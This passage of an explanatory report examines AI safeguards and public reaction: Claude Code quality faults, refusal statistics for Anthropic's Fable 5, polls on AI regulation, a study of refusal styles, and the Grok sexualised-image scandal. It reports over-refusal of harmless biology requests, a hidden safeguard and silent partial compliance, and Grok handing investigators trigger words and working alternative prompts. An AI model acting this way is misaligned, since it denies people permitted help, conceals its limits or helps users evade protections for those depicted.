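The share of users affected by a fault can also be much larger than the share of requests. In August 2025 a fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers, which made the answers worse. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the fault affected 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. But about 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during that period had at least one message go to the wrong server. People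 who send many requests have more chances to encounter a rare fault. Even at a steady 0.8%, someone who sent 50 independent requests would have about a one-in-three chance of encountering it.

A published rate may also cover only one layer of the system. In the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic (2026) reports how often its models declined harmless prompts on sensitive subjects. The prompts were in seven languages and covered 16 areas of the company's usage policy.

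| Model and setting | Harmless prompts declined |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5, through the API | 0.03% (± 0.02%) |
| Fable 5, through the API | 0.01% (± 0.01%) |
| Fable 5, in Anthropic's own app | 0.49% (± 0.07%) |

The Mythos 5 figure is for the underlying model without the safeguards Anthropic adds at release, so a separate classifier could still block nearly all biology prompts. The Fable 5 figures are harder to interpret because Anthropic ran the test with the classifiers and the fallback switched on. In its description of the test, Anthropic doesn't explain how it scored harmless prompts that a classifier flagged and Opus 4.8 then answered. If it counted these as answered, the refusal rate in the app could stay near zero however often the classifier intervened. The test may also have included few of the biology prompts that triggered the classifier. Either way, the 0.01% rate doesn't measure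 how often Fable would turn away a biologist.

The standing instructions a company adds to a model can matter a great deal, as another test in the card shows. Anthropic held simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm and judged whether Fable responded appropriately throughout. It did so in 58% of conversations through the API and 96% in Anthropic's app, which adds the company's own instructions. The margins of error are wide (14 and 6 percentage points), but the difference is too large to be chance. Someone in distress who uses another company's app built on Fable may get much less protection than the 96% suggests, unless that company has written similar instructions.

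The tested version may also differ from the one a person uses. The card describes its Fable 5 results as a snapshot from early June 2026 and notes that Anthropic updates classifiers and instructions on a different schedule from models. The company narrowed Fable's biology block that August, so a June measurement of the block would have been out of date by September. A model can also change while keeping its name. When OpenAI withdrew its flattering update in April 2025, people who used "GPT-4o" a week apart were talking to different versions. Complaints go out of date too, so a screenshot from July is poor evidence about a product that changed in August.

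To show that a published rate is false, a critic has to measure what the company measured, using the same kind of request in the same product at about the same time. Likewise, a company can't refute a complaint by citing a rate from a different group, layer or version.

### The complaints about Claude Code

In early 2026 many programmers became convinced that Claude had got worse. Most complaints were about Claude Code, which can read, write and run code on a programmer's computer. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, reported that users said it ignored instructions, took poor shortcuts and made more mistakes on complex work. Some suspected that Anthropic was short of computing power and deliberately giving them worse answers. A spokesperson denied that the company degrades its models to cope with demand.

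The most detailed complaint was an analysis that appeared to come from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip company AMD. According to the analysis, between late February and early March Claude went from reading several files before changing anything to editing with much less preparation. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied that some of the data had probably been misread. He said Anthropic had stopped showing users the model's full reasoning but had not reduced the reasoning itself. In other replies he acknowledged that the company had lowered the tool's default "effort", which governs how much the model reasons before it acts.

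Later in April, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the problems to three changes:

1. On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default effort from high to medium, because long periods of reasoning could make the program appear frozen. It reversed this on 7 April.
2. On 26 March it released a change that was supposed to clear old reasoning once, after a session had been idle for an hour. A bug cleared it again at every later turn, so Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
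3. On 16 April it added an instruction to keep Claude's messages short. A broader test later found that this lowered one score by 3%, and Anthropic removed it on 20 April.

Willison (2026) concluded that the complaints had been "grounded in real problems", although the models themselves were not the cause. If Anthropic's account is right, users had noticed a real decline, but those who suspected a response to a computing shortage were wrong about the cause. None of the three changes was a safety measure.

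Anthropic's assurance that it never intentionally degrades its models does not cover its products' default settings. It deliberately lowered the default effort level after its own tests showed that lower effort gave slightly worse results with much shorter waits. The model was the same, but the product became less capable unless the user changed the setting. Anthropic announced the change inside Claude Code and later called it the wrong tradeoff.

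The default effort setting also can't explain every complaint. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a research manager at Microsoft, had set effort to the maximum and still described two weeks of sloppy work. The bug might explain his experience, but the shift in Laurenzo's analysis seems to have begun in late February, before the first of the three changes, so at least part of it remains unexplained.

Anthropic's staff and tests did not reproduce the problems at first. Similarly, in August 2025, users had noticed the misrouted requests and two other faults before the company understood them. Its tests had missed those faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read.

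These episodes are a good reason to investigate a wave of complaints, but they don't show that such complaints are usually right, because a company is more likely to publish an explanation when it finds a fault than when it finds nothing. Both times, Anthropic said the early reports were hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback, which suggests that some users complain of a decline even when nothing has changed.

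Users can sometimes tell a safeguard from a fault by what the problem depends on. A safeguard usually depends on the subject of the request, while a fault is more likely to depend on the date, product or session length. In early April, for example, a programmer could have run the same task in Claude Code and through the API, which Anthropic says was unaffected. Better results from the API would have pointed to a problem in Claude Code. To look for a hidden safeguard, she could compare equally difficult tasks inside and outside the suspected subject area. She would need to run each task many times, because answers vary by chance. Even then, she might be unable to tell a hidden limit, such as Fable's original one on AI research, from a model that is weaker in that area.

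### What would catch a mismatch

A visible notice can show users when a safeguard intervenes, but it doesn't reveal faults the company hasn't noticed, or cases where a model gives a summary instead of the full text without disclosing it. The notice also may not reach the person affected. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable through the API, the reason goes to the software that sent the request, and the app's users see it only if its developer chose to display it.

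Published fallback rates can reveal patterns that individual users can't see, but only if companies give a rate for each field, the share of users affected, and the version and dates. Even then, the figures would not show whether the flags were correct, and outsiders would have to trust the company's counting. In a related proposal, *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, Chan calls for developers to explain how they make models follow their specifications and to report how far they succeed. Such reports would cover the model's own over-refusals, which fallback rates leave out.

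Outside audits rely less on the company's word and can find changes it has not announced, but they are expensive to do well. Dai and colleagues estimate that running their test weekly on two OpenAI models and DeepSeek would cost between $11,180 and $14,300 a year in API fees. They add that repeating the prompts to measure random variation could multiply the cost a hundredfold, which would bring it to more than $1 million. Audits through the API also miss safeguards that exist only in a company's app, and may miss limits that apply only to certain users. Assessors working inside the company could look for both if the company gave them enough access.

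It is harder to check whether a company is running the system it has described. Ahmed and colleagues cite earlier studies showing that providers may serve compressed versions of a model without saying so. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* warns that a company could also leave the model unchanged but alter its answers as it runs, perhaps only for one political party or one person. In its constitution, Anthropic tells Claude to be open about any way it is failing to help. The hidden safeguard in Fable would have concealed such failures, because Anthropic had applied it on top of the model that the constitution describes.

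Forethought proposes that companies promise not to alter answers in undisclosed ways, and that they hold the whole deployed system to their published specification or write a separate "system spec" for it. Employees who found a clear breach could then report it. But a promise alone wouldn't expose breaches, and Forethought concedes that the protection would be "rather weak", so it recommends third-party verification later.

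That verification would have to cover more than the model's weights. Even if an auditor had confirmed that Anthropic was using the right weights, the company could still have weakened Fable's answers by changing the prompt or adding a steering vector. Claude Code would also have passed a weights check throughout March and April, because the faults were in the software and settings around the model.

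## Do the loudest complaints speak for most people?

Testing a model repeatedly can show how often it refuses a prompt, but not how many people mind the refusals. The most visible evidence of that is what users post online, which comes only from people who chose to post. National polls reach a much broader public, but their questions are mostly about AI in general, not the safeguards users complain about.

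### Who posts and who doesn't

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot has 100,000 users and wrongly blocks 2,000 of them in a month. Five percent of those users are annoyed enough to complain online, while only 0.1% of the other 98,000 users post to say the chatbot works well. That makes 100 complaints and 98 compliments. Someone reading the posts would think users were evenly divided, although 98% of them weren't wrongly blocked.

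This distortion is called self-selection because the people in the sample put themselves there. Repeat posting makes it worse. If each person who complains posts five times and each satisfied user posts once, 84% of the posts will be complaints, even though the number of unhappy users hasn't changed. Ten accounts wrote more than a quarter of the #Keep4o posts that Lai studied.

Self-selection can also hide discontent, because some people who dislike a product leave without telling anyone. If 10,000 of a product's 100,000 users are unhappy and 4,000 of them leave, the unhappy share of those who remain falls from 10% to about 6%. A company that surveyed only its current customers would see an improvement even though nobody had become happier.

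Most people were not in a position to join these arguments. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that 51% of US adults did not use chatbots at all and 24% used one daily. While 44% of adults used ChatGPT, 6% used Claude. One in ten used chatbots for emotional support and 4% for companionship. The users who grieved for GPT-4o and the biologists whom Fable 5 turned away were therefore small parts of the public, though their complaints may still have been right.

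### What national polls find

Pollsters reduce self-selection by choosing whom to ask. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) summarises results from the AP-NORC Center, which recruits its panel by random sampling. The survey in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also uses a randomly recruited panel. People who are angry about a chatbot cannot sign themselves up, though those invited can still decline to take part.

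The table also includes a Reuters/Ipsos poll from The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*.

| Poll | Dates in 2026 and sample | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | 17–23 February, 5,119 adults | Is AI advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 63% too quickly, 2% too slowly, 19% right pace, 16% not sure |
| Pew Research Center | Same poll | How confident are you that US companies will develop and use AI responsibly? | 59% have little or no confidence |
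| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 16 June–19 July, 1,320 adults | Has the government done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI? | 68% too little, 8% too much, 22% about right |
| Reuters/Ipsos, in The Straits Times | Four days to 20 September, 1,277 adults | Would slowing AI development be a good or a bad thing? | 55% good, 13% bad, the rest unsure or no answer |
| AP-NORC, in Labow | 24–28 September, 2,140 adults | Is AI in the US developing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 64% too quickly, 8% too slowly, about a quarter right pace |

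Other polls had similar results. In March, 74% of adults told Quinnipiac University (2026) that the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, up from 69% a year earlier. Reuters/Ipsos surveyed 4,506 adults in early October, including 3,526 registered voters (udn, *對AI疑慮升高*), and found that 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans supported stricter regulation (CNA, *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*).

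Trust in companies is low too. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 27% trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025. Among adults under 30, the figure fell from 30% to 20%. But Gallup's question covers any business that uses AI, so it doesn't isolate trust in frontier AI developers such as OpenAI. In the Pew survey, 67% also had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively.

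General concern about AI has also been much steadier than the online arguments. In June 2026, 52% of adults told Pew Research Center (2026) that the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited. The figure was 52% in 2023, 51% in 2024 and 50% in 2025, after a large rise from 38% in December 2022.

All these polls are American, but ChatGPT and Claude have users in many countries. Users in Brazil or India may have quite different views about how fast AI should develop, or about an American company deciding what a chatbot will answer.

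### How wording moves the answer

The share of people who think AI is bad for society seems to depend heavily on whether they can choose a middle answer. An ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll found that 57% thought it was bad and 42% thought it was good, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Those figures add up to 99%, which suggests that the question had no middle option. When Gallup let people answer that AI did equal amounts of harm and good, 52% chose that answer, while 39% said it did more harm and 9% said it did more good. An AI company that quoted only the 42%, or a critic who quoted only the 57%, would leave out the ambivalence that about half the public expresses when given the option.

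Questions about pace vary less, but the results still differ. In an Economist/YouGov poll, 71% thought AI was moving too fast, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). Gold's *The public wants a say in AI development* (2026) puts the figure at half. Gold's poll covered voters rather than all adults, which may explain part of the gap.

Questions that ask people to choose between two goals usually produce the largest majorities for caution:

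- In the 2025 Axios Harris poll, 77% wanted companies to get AI right even if that meant slower progress, and 23% wanted rapid advances despite possible mistakes, according to The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025).
- In December 2025, about eight in ten of 1,001 voters preferred careful development to rapid advances meant to keep ahead of countries like China, according to Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*.
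- In May 2026, 80% of 1,002 voters put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation, and 19% chose innovation, according to Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026).

Few people will say they want a company to get something wrong, so the framing of a poll question can matter a lot. In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% said safe and responsible development was more important than staying ahead of the world, but only 55% of the same respondents said slowing down would be good. The second figure is the better measure of willingness to slow development, because people were asked directly about a slowdown and could say they weren't sure.

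Support for regulating AI also varies with the purpose given in the poll question. Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025) found that in August 2025, 68% of Americans said the government should regulate AI to ensure public safety, and 61% said it should to ensure economic stability. In a Gallup poll cited by Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, 80% wanted to keep rules for "AI safety and data security" even if AI developed more slowly, though some of them may have cared mainly about their personal data.

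### Support for safety and support for a refusal

None of these questions was about whether Fable should decline to discuss toxicology, or whether ChatGPT should move a sad conversation to another model. Respondents can take "safety" to mean many things. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that about eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll said it was highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. A truck driver who fears for his job can want much stricter rules without having any view on biology classifiers.

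Some of the public's hopes conflict with the strictest safeguards. In the spring round of the Annenberg survey, 57% expected AI to have a positive effect on medical research and 16% expected a negative one. Medical research was the only one of 13 areas where optimists outnumbered pessimists. Someone who supports regulation could therefore be dismayed to learn that a company had blocked cancer researchers from its best model.

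Distrust of companies is just as ambiguous, because people who want opposite changes can give a pollster the same answer. Unutmaz, the immunologist who objected to one company deciding what people may ask, might say he had little confidence in AI companies, and so might a parent who thinks ChatGPT protects teenagers too little.

Annenberg's comparison by frequency of use is the closest these polls come to the views of people who encounter safeguards. Among people who had used AI many times or almost every day in the past month, 63% thought the government had done too little to regulate it and 6% thought it had done too much. Among those who had not used it at all, 71% said too little and 13% too much. Frequent users were a little more content with the status quo, but they were no more likely to think that regulation had gone too far. This makes it hard to argue that people want rules only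 because they don't know the technology. It doesn't show that frequent users like the refusals they get, since someone can want both stricter laws and a chatbot that refuses less often.

Annenberg's summer round began four days after Anthropic switched Fable off and ended well after the model had returned. In that round, 8% thought the government had done too much, the same share as in the spring. Any anger the ban caused among Claude's users did not visibly change national opinion about regulation.

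### An experiment on how to refuse

People's reactions to a refusal are easier to study in an experiment. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) had 480 people in the United States each judge eight chatbot answers, or 3,840 in all. The participants came from Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research.

Each person used four mock chatbots, one each for dangerous or sensitive topics, offensive language, false information and privacy. With each chatbot, they picked two topics and saw a question about each, one with a harmless motive and the other with a malicious one. The questions looked innocent without the motive. For example, someone asking how to make fire without matches was either preparing for a camping trip or planning to destroy evidence of a crime.

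GPT-4o had written five kinds of answer to each question in advance:

- a direct refusal, which declined without giving a reason
- an explained refusal, which declined and said why
- a redirection, which declined but offered related information
- partial compliance, which gave general information, left out anything specific, and never said that it was holding back
- full compliance, which answered the question

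Some participants got full answers to harmless requests and one of the four weaker answers to malicious ones. The others got full answers to malicious requests and one of the weaker answers to harmless ones. After each answer, participants filled in ten seven-point scales. They rated how far the chatbot had complied, how far it should have complied, whether the answer matched their expectations, and how ethically appropriate, helpful and transparent it was. They also rated how satisfied, frustrated and distressed they felt, and how likely they were to use the chatbot again. The averages below are calculated from the effects that Zheng and colleagues report.

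| Answer | Satisfaction | Helpfulness | Frustration | Transparency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | 5.52 | 5.38 | 2.30 | 5.35 |
| Partial compliance | 4.11 | 3.96 | 3.41 | 4.41 |
| Explained refusal | 2.84 | 2.30 | 4.61 | 4.25 |
| Redirection | 2.78 | 2.59 | 4.57 | 3.58 |
| Direct refusal | 2.07 | 1.70 | 5.15 | 2.72 |

Partial compliance reduced satisfaction about 60% less than a direct refusal did, partly because it gave participants some information about their subject and partly because they largely took it for a real answer. They rated it only 1.3 points less compliant than full compliance, compared with 4.2 points less for a direct refusal.

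Participants also thought partial compliance was about as transparent as a refusal that gave its reasons, even though it concealed that anything was missing. Partial compliance, the most popular strategy, is therefore a kind of hidden safeguard. The researchers who objected to Fable's hidden limit knew about it, while the participants were judging answers that never disclosed one. Zheng and colleagues did not test answers that give general information and admit to leaving out the details. Redirection was the closest strategy they tested, and participants liked it much less than partial compliance.

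The motive explained almost none of the variation in the ratings. For ethical appropriateness, it explained about 0.04%, compared with 22% for the type of answer. People did take motive into account, but its effects on different types of answer partly cancelled out. Based on the sum of the reported effects, people rated a direct refusal about 1.1 points more appropriate when the motive was malicious, and a full answer about 0.3 points less appropriate.

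Zheng and colleagues also conclude that people with malicious motives reacted more negatively to refusals, but their figures don't support this for direct refusals. A direct refusal lowered satisfaction by 3.9 points when the motive was harmless and 3.3 when it was malicious, both compared with a full answer to a harmless request. The mistake comes from interpreting one term of their statistical model alone, when the design of the experiment means it has to be interpreted together with the others.

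People playing a malicious role were nearly as satisfied with a full answer as people playing a harmless role. User satisfaction can therefore help developers decide how to word a refusal, but not what to refuse. Current systems may not be using it even to word refusals. Zheng and colleagues found that nine language models rarely chose partial compliance, and that the models developers use to score answers during training often ranked it last.

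Rating sample answers is also quite different from using a chatbot every day. Participants had no task to finish, so they never found out whether a vague answer would have failed them. A camper with wet wood would find out quickly, and might then wish the chatbot had simply refused. Participants couldn't rephrase the question or switch chatbots, and the experiment can't show how irritation builds over a month of refusals. Zheng and colleagues also couldn't confirm that people stayed in their assigned roles. In addition, even a vague answer could partly address many of the questions, such as "How do vaccines work?"

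### Reader polls, ratings and cancellations

People in these arguments often cite quicker measures of opinion. The writer whom Claude refused over the alien story included a poll in the article, asking Claude users whether they had noticed the chatbot "pushing back harder". It received 631 votes, according to Android Authority. The voters had opened an article whose headline claimed that new models were ruining Claude, so the margin of error for a random sample of that size, about four percentage points, doesn't apply. More votes from the same readers wouldn't make the sample representative. The question was also leading, and a reader who had never used Claude could presumably vote.

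App ratings come from more people but are harder to interpret. A one-star rating might be about a refusal, a crash or the price, and only a written review can show which. Apps often prompt users for ratings, so the score also depends on which users they prompt and when. Programmers who use a model through the API have no app to rate, so the ratings leave out many of the people who ran into Fable's blocks in their work. A company could learn very little about its safeguards from the average score, but a sudden drop on the day of a policy change would be worth investigating, particularly if reviewers mentioned the policy.

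Cancelling means giving up the service, so it is stronger evidence of displeasure than a post. But people cancel for several reasons at once. Before the refusals became a problem, the Android Authority writer had thought about leaving Claude for Gemini because Gemini was better value. If the writer had left in July, a count of cancellations could not have separated the two causes. Such counts also leave out free users, who have no subscription to cancel, and a threat to cancel is no stronger evidence than any other post unless the user follows through.

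The share of users who choose an older model has a similar weakness. The same writer had the least trouble with Opus 4.6 and 4.7, so a similar user might choose an older Claude model to avoid refusals. Another customer might choose it because it was cheaper or because their program depended on it. The share also depends on who can choose and how easily, as it did when OpenAI counted GPT-4o's remaining users. To connect any of these measures with a safeguard, a company would have to compare similar users who did and did not encounter that safeguard.

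### When a small group is the right one to ask

People who complain could reply that they never claimed to be typical. A national poll is almost useless for finding out how Fable's block affected biologists. If 6% of adults use Claude, a random sample of 2,140 adults would include about 128 Claude users. If one in 50 of those users worked in biology, the sample would include two or three such biologists. A majority can also approve of a restriction because it burdens only other people.

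The number of people complaining matters even less when the question is whether a fault exists. The programmers who noticed that Claude Code had got worse were a tiny part of the public, and most people could not have checked their claim. One reproducible case was enough to prove them right, even if a poll had shown that 95% of customers were satisfied.

This reply works for claims about harm or faults, but not for claims about what users want. A biologist can show from her own experience that a safeguard blocked her work, but she needs evidence about other users to claim that most of them want it removed. Similarly, the #Keep4o campaigners could describe their own loss with authority, but they couldn't speak for people who had switched to GPT-5 and no longer thought about GPT-4o.

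It also doesn't show which small group should prevail. The people a safeguard protects are often few too, and they are even less likely to post. A teenager whom ChatGPT steered towards help may never mention it, and nobody can speak for the people who would have been harmed by an attack that a classifier prevented. Online opinion therefore leans towards the people safeguards obstruct, except after a visible tragedy, when victims' families have a strong reason to speak.

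A company could get much better evidence by using its own records to survey random samples of users whose requests a safeguard had flagged, similar users who had never been flagged, and former customers. It could ask them all the same questions and report the biologists' answers separately. Former customers would be the hardest to reach. The answers would show how many people the safeguard had obstructed and how much each had lost, but not whether it had prevented any harm.

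## What public reaction has changed in releases and regulation

A complaint shared by only a few people can change a company's policy. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for a small minority of its users, and Anthropic stopped hiding a safeguard after AI researchers objected. The best evidence comes from individual cases, because polls can't show which complaints companies acted on or whether people were safer afterwards. In most of the well-known cases, users wanted a limit loosened or a product restored. In January 2026, however, people were outraged that Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's platform X, had too few limits.

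### Leaving and complaining

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people can respond to the decline of an organisation they rely on by leaving, which he called exit, or by complaining, which he called voice. When customers leave, a company loses money but doesn't learn what went wrong. It can learn that from complaints, but managers can ignore them more easily if they don't expect anyone to leave. Hirschman also warned that when leaving is easy, the customers who care most about quality are often the first to go, and the company loses its most useful critics.

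Casual ChatGPT users can quickly switch to another chatbot, but a complaint from one of them carries little weight. GPT-4o's devoted users protested loudly out of loyalty to the model, but their threats to leave OpenAI were less believable because no other company offered it.

Biologists could take their questions to another company, though they would lose a lot if Fable 5 was as far ahead as Anthropic claimed. Open-source developers have a more secure alternative in the open models they have already downloaded, though these may be weaker. Employees can both resign and complain, as David Robinson did when he published his reasons for leaving OpenAI.

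Companies respond more to complaints when they believe people will leave. OpenAI promised to let security researchers opt out of having their Daybreak Blue sessions used for training after some of them said they would quit the programme. There were far fewer of these researchers than #Keep4o campaigners, but they had other tools they could use, and OpenAI wanted their business.

Some people affected by a safety policy can't respond by cancelling a subscription because they were never customers. If a stranger gives a woman's photograph to a chatbot, for example, she can complain, but she depends heavily on regulators and courts.

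### How X came to restrict Grok's images

Musk's company xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, makes Grok, which runs inside X and as a separate app and website. In late December 2025, X users began posting photographs of real people and asking Grok to undress them or put them in bikinis. Grok publicly posted the altered pictures in reply. Most of the targets were women and girls.

Virginia later sued over these images. Its complaint cites an estimate that Grok posted about 3 million sexualised images on X between 29 December and 8 January, including about 23,000 of children, according to FOX 5 DC's *Virginia sues SpaceX, X and xAI over explicit, child exploitation deepfakes* (2026).

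X acknowledged failures in its safeguards on 2 January, according to Pulso's *X refuerza medidas contra deepfakes sexuales de menores en Grok* (2026). Musk seemed less troubled. According to Harrison Dupré's *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (2026), Musk first laughed at the altered images, and he praised X's user growth while they were spreading. The people in the pictures therefore got no help from users leaving X, and if anything, the weak safeguards were attracting users.

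Ofcom (2026), the UK's online safety regulator, contacted X on Monday 5 January and gave it until Friday to explain how it was protecting users. That Friday, X limited Grok's image replies to paying subscribers. Free users could still alter pictures in other ways, including through the separate app and website. Whatever X intended, this first restriction gave people who wanted these images a reason to pay. Virginia says in its complaint that X's revenue from mobile app purchases rose 18% in a single day.

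Indonesia then blocked Grok on 10 January, and Malaysia did the same the next day. On 12 January Ofcom opened a formal investigation under the Online Safety Act, which requires platforms to assess the risk of illegal content and remove it quickly once they know about it. Ofcom can fine a company £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases it can ask a court to order internet providers to block a site.

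On 14 January the British prime minister told Parliament he had been informed that X was acting to comply with UK law. X then said it had stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. DW reported that the ban also covered paying subscribers. But according to Crowell & Moring's *UK regulators move to curb AI nudification tools*, it applied only "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal".

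Malaysia restored access to the chatbot on 23 January, after X said it had added protections, and Indonesia did so on 1 February. In Hirschman's terms, a national block is an exit that the state imposes on every user at once. It is much harder for a company to ignore than scattered cancellations, but it also cuts off people who were using the chatbot harmlessly.

On 26 January the European Commission began investigating X under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create (European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026)). An official said X's fixes had not convinced the Commission. Reuters found that Grok would still make sexualised images even when users said the subjects had not consented, according to CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist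 over X's handling of illegal content*.

### Grok since October 2026

Nine months after opening its investigation, Ofcom had not decided whether X had broken the law. It said in October that it had gathered its evidence and would now decide. If it thinks X failed in its duties, it must issue a provisional view and let the company respond before reaching a final decision.

Ofcom had been unable to investigate the creation of illegal images in the separate Grok service because of gaps in how the Act covers chatbots. After further talks with Ofcom, SpaceXAI nevertheless stopped people with UK internet addresses from making or viewing pornography with the service's image tool. It also restricted companion chatbots, such as Ani, from having sexually explicit conversations with UK users. Ofcom had more influence than its formal powers suggest, though SpaceXAI may have expected Parliament to extend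 those powers if the company refused.

On 23 November Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, which now owns xAI, Musk's AI company. Virginia alleges that Musk personally pressed staff to loosen Grok's content restrictions in 2025, when xAI was behind its rivals, and that the company's safety team had only two or three people before the image tool launched. The companies have not yet answered these allegations in court.

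X published a defence the same day. It said that people who made such images had deliberately broken its terms and that it had strengthened its protections immediately. It also said that classifiers now check each request before Grok makes an image, and each image afterwards. The word "immediately" is hard to reconcile with the dates, because X announced its broader restriction 12 days after acknowledging the failures.

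The protections still had gaps. Shortly before the lawsuit, state investigators used a test account to sexualise ordinary photographs of real people. When Grok blocked a request, it identified the words that had triggered the filter and provided alternative prompts that worked. This is an extreme example of the problem Anthropic cited when it hid its safeguard in Fable 5, but a company can tell users that a limit has applied without telling them how to get around it.

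Reports to the authorities can also give a misleading impression of protection. According to Virginia's complaint, xAI sent more than 135,000 reports of suspected child exploitation to the US clearing house for such cases between September and December 2025. Police initially could not use more than 90% of them because xAI had left out basic information about the users and their locations.

### What changed after each protest

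The table compares the Grok episode with four disputes over products from OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Case | Who objected | How fast the company moved | What changed | What did not | Protection gained or lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's removal, August 2025 | Subscribers who relied on it for work or companionship | Promised its return the next day and restored it within five days | Paying users got it back | Free users did not | Probably some loss, since GPT-5 handled mental health emergencies better |
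| GPT-4o's retirement, February 2026 | #Keep4o campaigners | No reversal | OpenAI later gave longer notice for some other models | GPT-4o stayed out of ChatGPT | Probably some gain in ChatGPT, but possible loss for users who rebuilt the model elsewhere |
| Fable 5's hidden safeguard, June 2026 | AI researchers and open-source developers | One day | Users now see a notice and get an older model | The limit on frontier AI work | Mixed, since outsiders can check the safeguard but can also probe it |
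| Fable 5's biology block, June 2026 | Biologists and other users | About two months | Biology fallbacks fell by about 85% | Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked | Unclear without the rate of missed harmful requests |
| Grok's sexualised images, January 2026 | People in the images, the wider public and governments | About two weeks to a paywall, then five days to a broader limit | X restricted edits of real people | Investigators could still make such images in November | Some gain, but incomplete |

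How quickly a company responds to a complaint is a poor measure of how seriously it took it. OpenAI could respond quickly because it still had GPT-4o, and Anthropic could because it already had a visible fallback that it could use for AI research. Retraining a biology classifier takes longer, and Fable was offline for nearly three weeks of the two months that biologists waited.

The companies also tended to grant the part of a complaint that was easiest for them to grant. OpenAI restored GPT-4o only for paying users. X limited its image replies to subscribers before it restricted them for everyone. Anthropic gave AI researchers the notice they wanted but not the model's full help.

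Some concessions require a good deal of computing power. After the GPT-5 launch, for example, OpenAI let paying users send 3,000 requests a week to the model's slower reasoning mode, Platformer reported. Even so, a quick concession doesn't show that a company has accepted the whole criticism.

### Which pressure worked

Anthropic's reversal over the hidden safeguard is the clearest case of public reaction changing a policy. It came the day after launch and changed exactly what people had objected to, and nobody has attributed it to a regulator's demand. Anthropic was planning a stock market listing and may have worried about its reputation, but that worry would explain why the protest worked rather than being a separate cause.

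Public reaction almost as clearly brought back GPT-4o, since Altman admitted that removing it was a mistake and restored it within days of the protest. Platformer described an angry Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes, whose author said GPT-4o had helped with anxiety and depression.

The effect of the biologists' complaints is much harder to determine. Anthropic had conceded at launch that the block was stricter than ideal, so the company might have narrowed the block in August even if nobody had complained. The ridicule may have made Anthropic act sooner, or persuaded it to allow questions about symptoms and coursework first. Anthropic's schedule from before the launch would help to show which of these happened.

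GPT-4o's retirement had several possible causes, including low use, OpenAI's private worries about harm and the families' lawsuits, any of which might have been enough. The protest didn't save the model, but it probably kept it in ChatGPT for another six months. Some users valued that time greatly. If the model was also harming people, as Altman said it was, the delay prolonged that harm, which fell on people other than the campaigners.

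Accounts differ on what caused the Grok restriction. Bloomberg Government's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) says that it followed widespread criticism, while Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Commission launches inquiry under DSA into X over sexually explicit images* says that X changed course under pressure from European regulators. Both can be true, because Ofcom acted on public reports. But where the limits applied suggests that the law mattered more. X reportedly applied its ban where the images were illegal, and SpaceXAI's later limits on pornography covered the UK. A company responding mainly to public disgust would have had little reason to restrict images only in certain places. Ofcom has an interest in claiming credit for the later limits, but where they applied supports its account.

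Even the paywall can't be attributed to public anger alone, because X introduced it on the day of Ofcom's deadline. Lawsuits are a less likely cause of the January changes. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI over altered pictures of her on 15 January, the day after X announced its broader limit. But X may have expected such lawsuits and made the changes partly to reduce its liability.

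Governments sometimes push companies towards less caution. Earlier in 2026 the US Department of War wanted full access to Claude, and Anthropic refused because of language that would have allowed mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The department then labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which limited military agencies' and defence contractors' use of its products, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez.

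### From outrage to law

The Grok images also affected the law, mostly by speeding up work already under way. On 12 January the UK government said that a ban on using AI to create intimate images of people without their consent would come into force that week. Parliament had passed that law in 2025, so the outrage can explain only the timing. In September Ofcom warned technology companies in general that they had only weeks left to put measures in place against illegal intimate images and deepfakes, which are realistic AI-made pictures or recordings of real people.

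The European Union's ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect in the first week of December. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, asks whether Europe needed a new rule or only needed to enforce its existing ones. X had published three annual risk reports under the Digital Services Act. None assessed Grok, and in one X called the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X should have included Grok in the reports because it was part of X's service or closely related to it.

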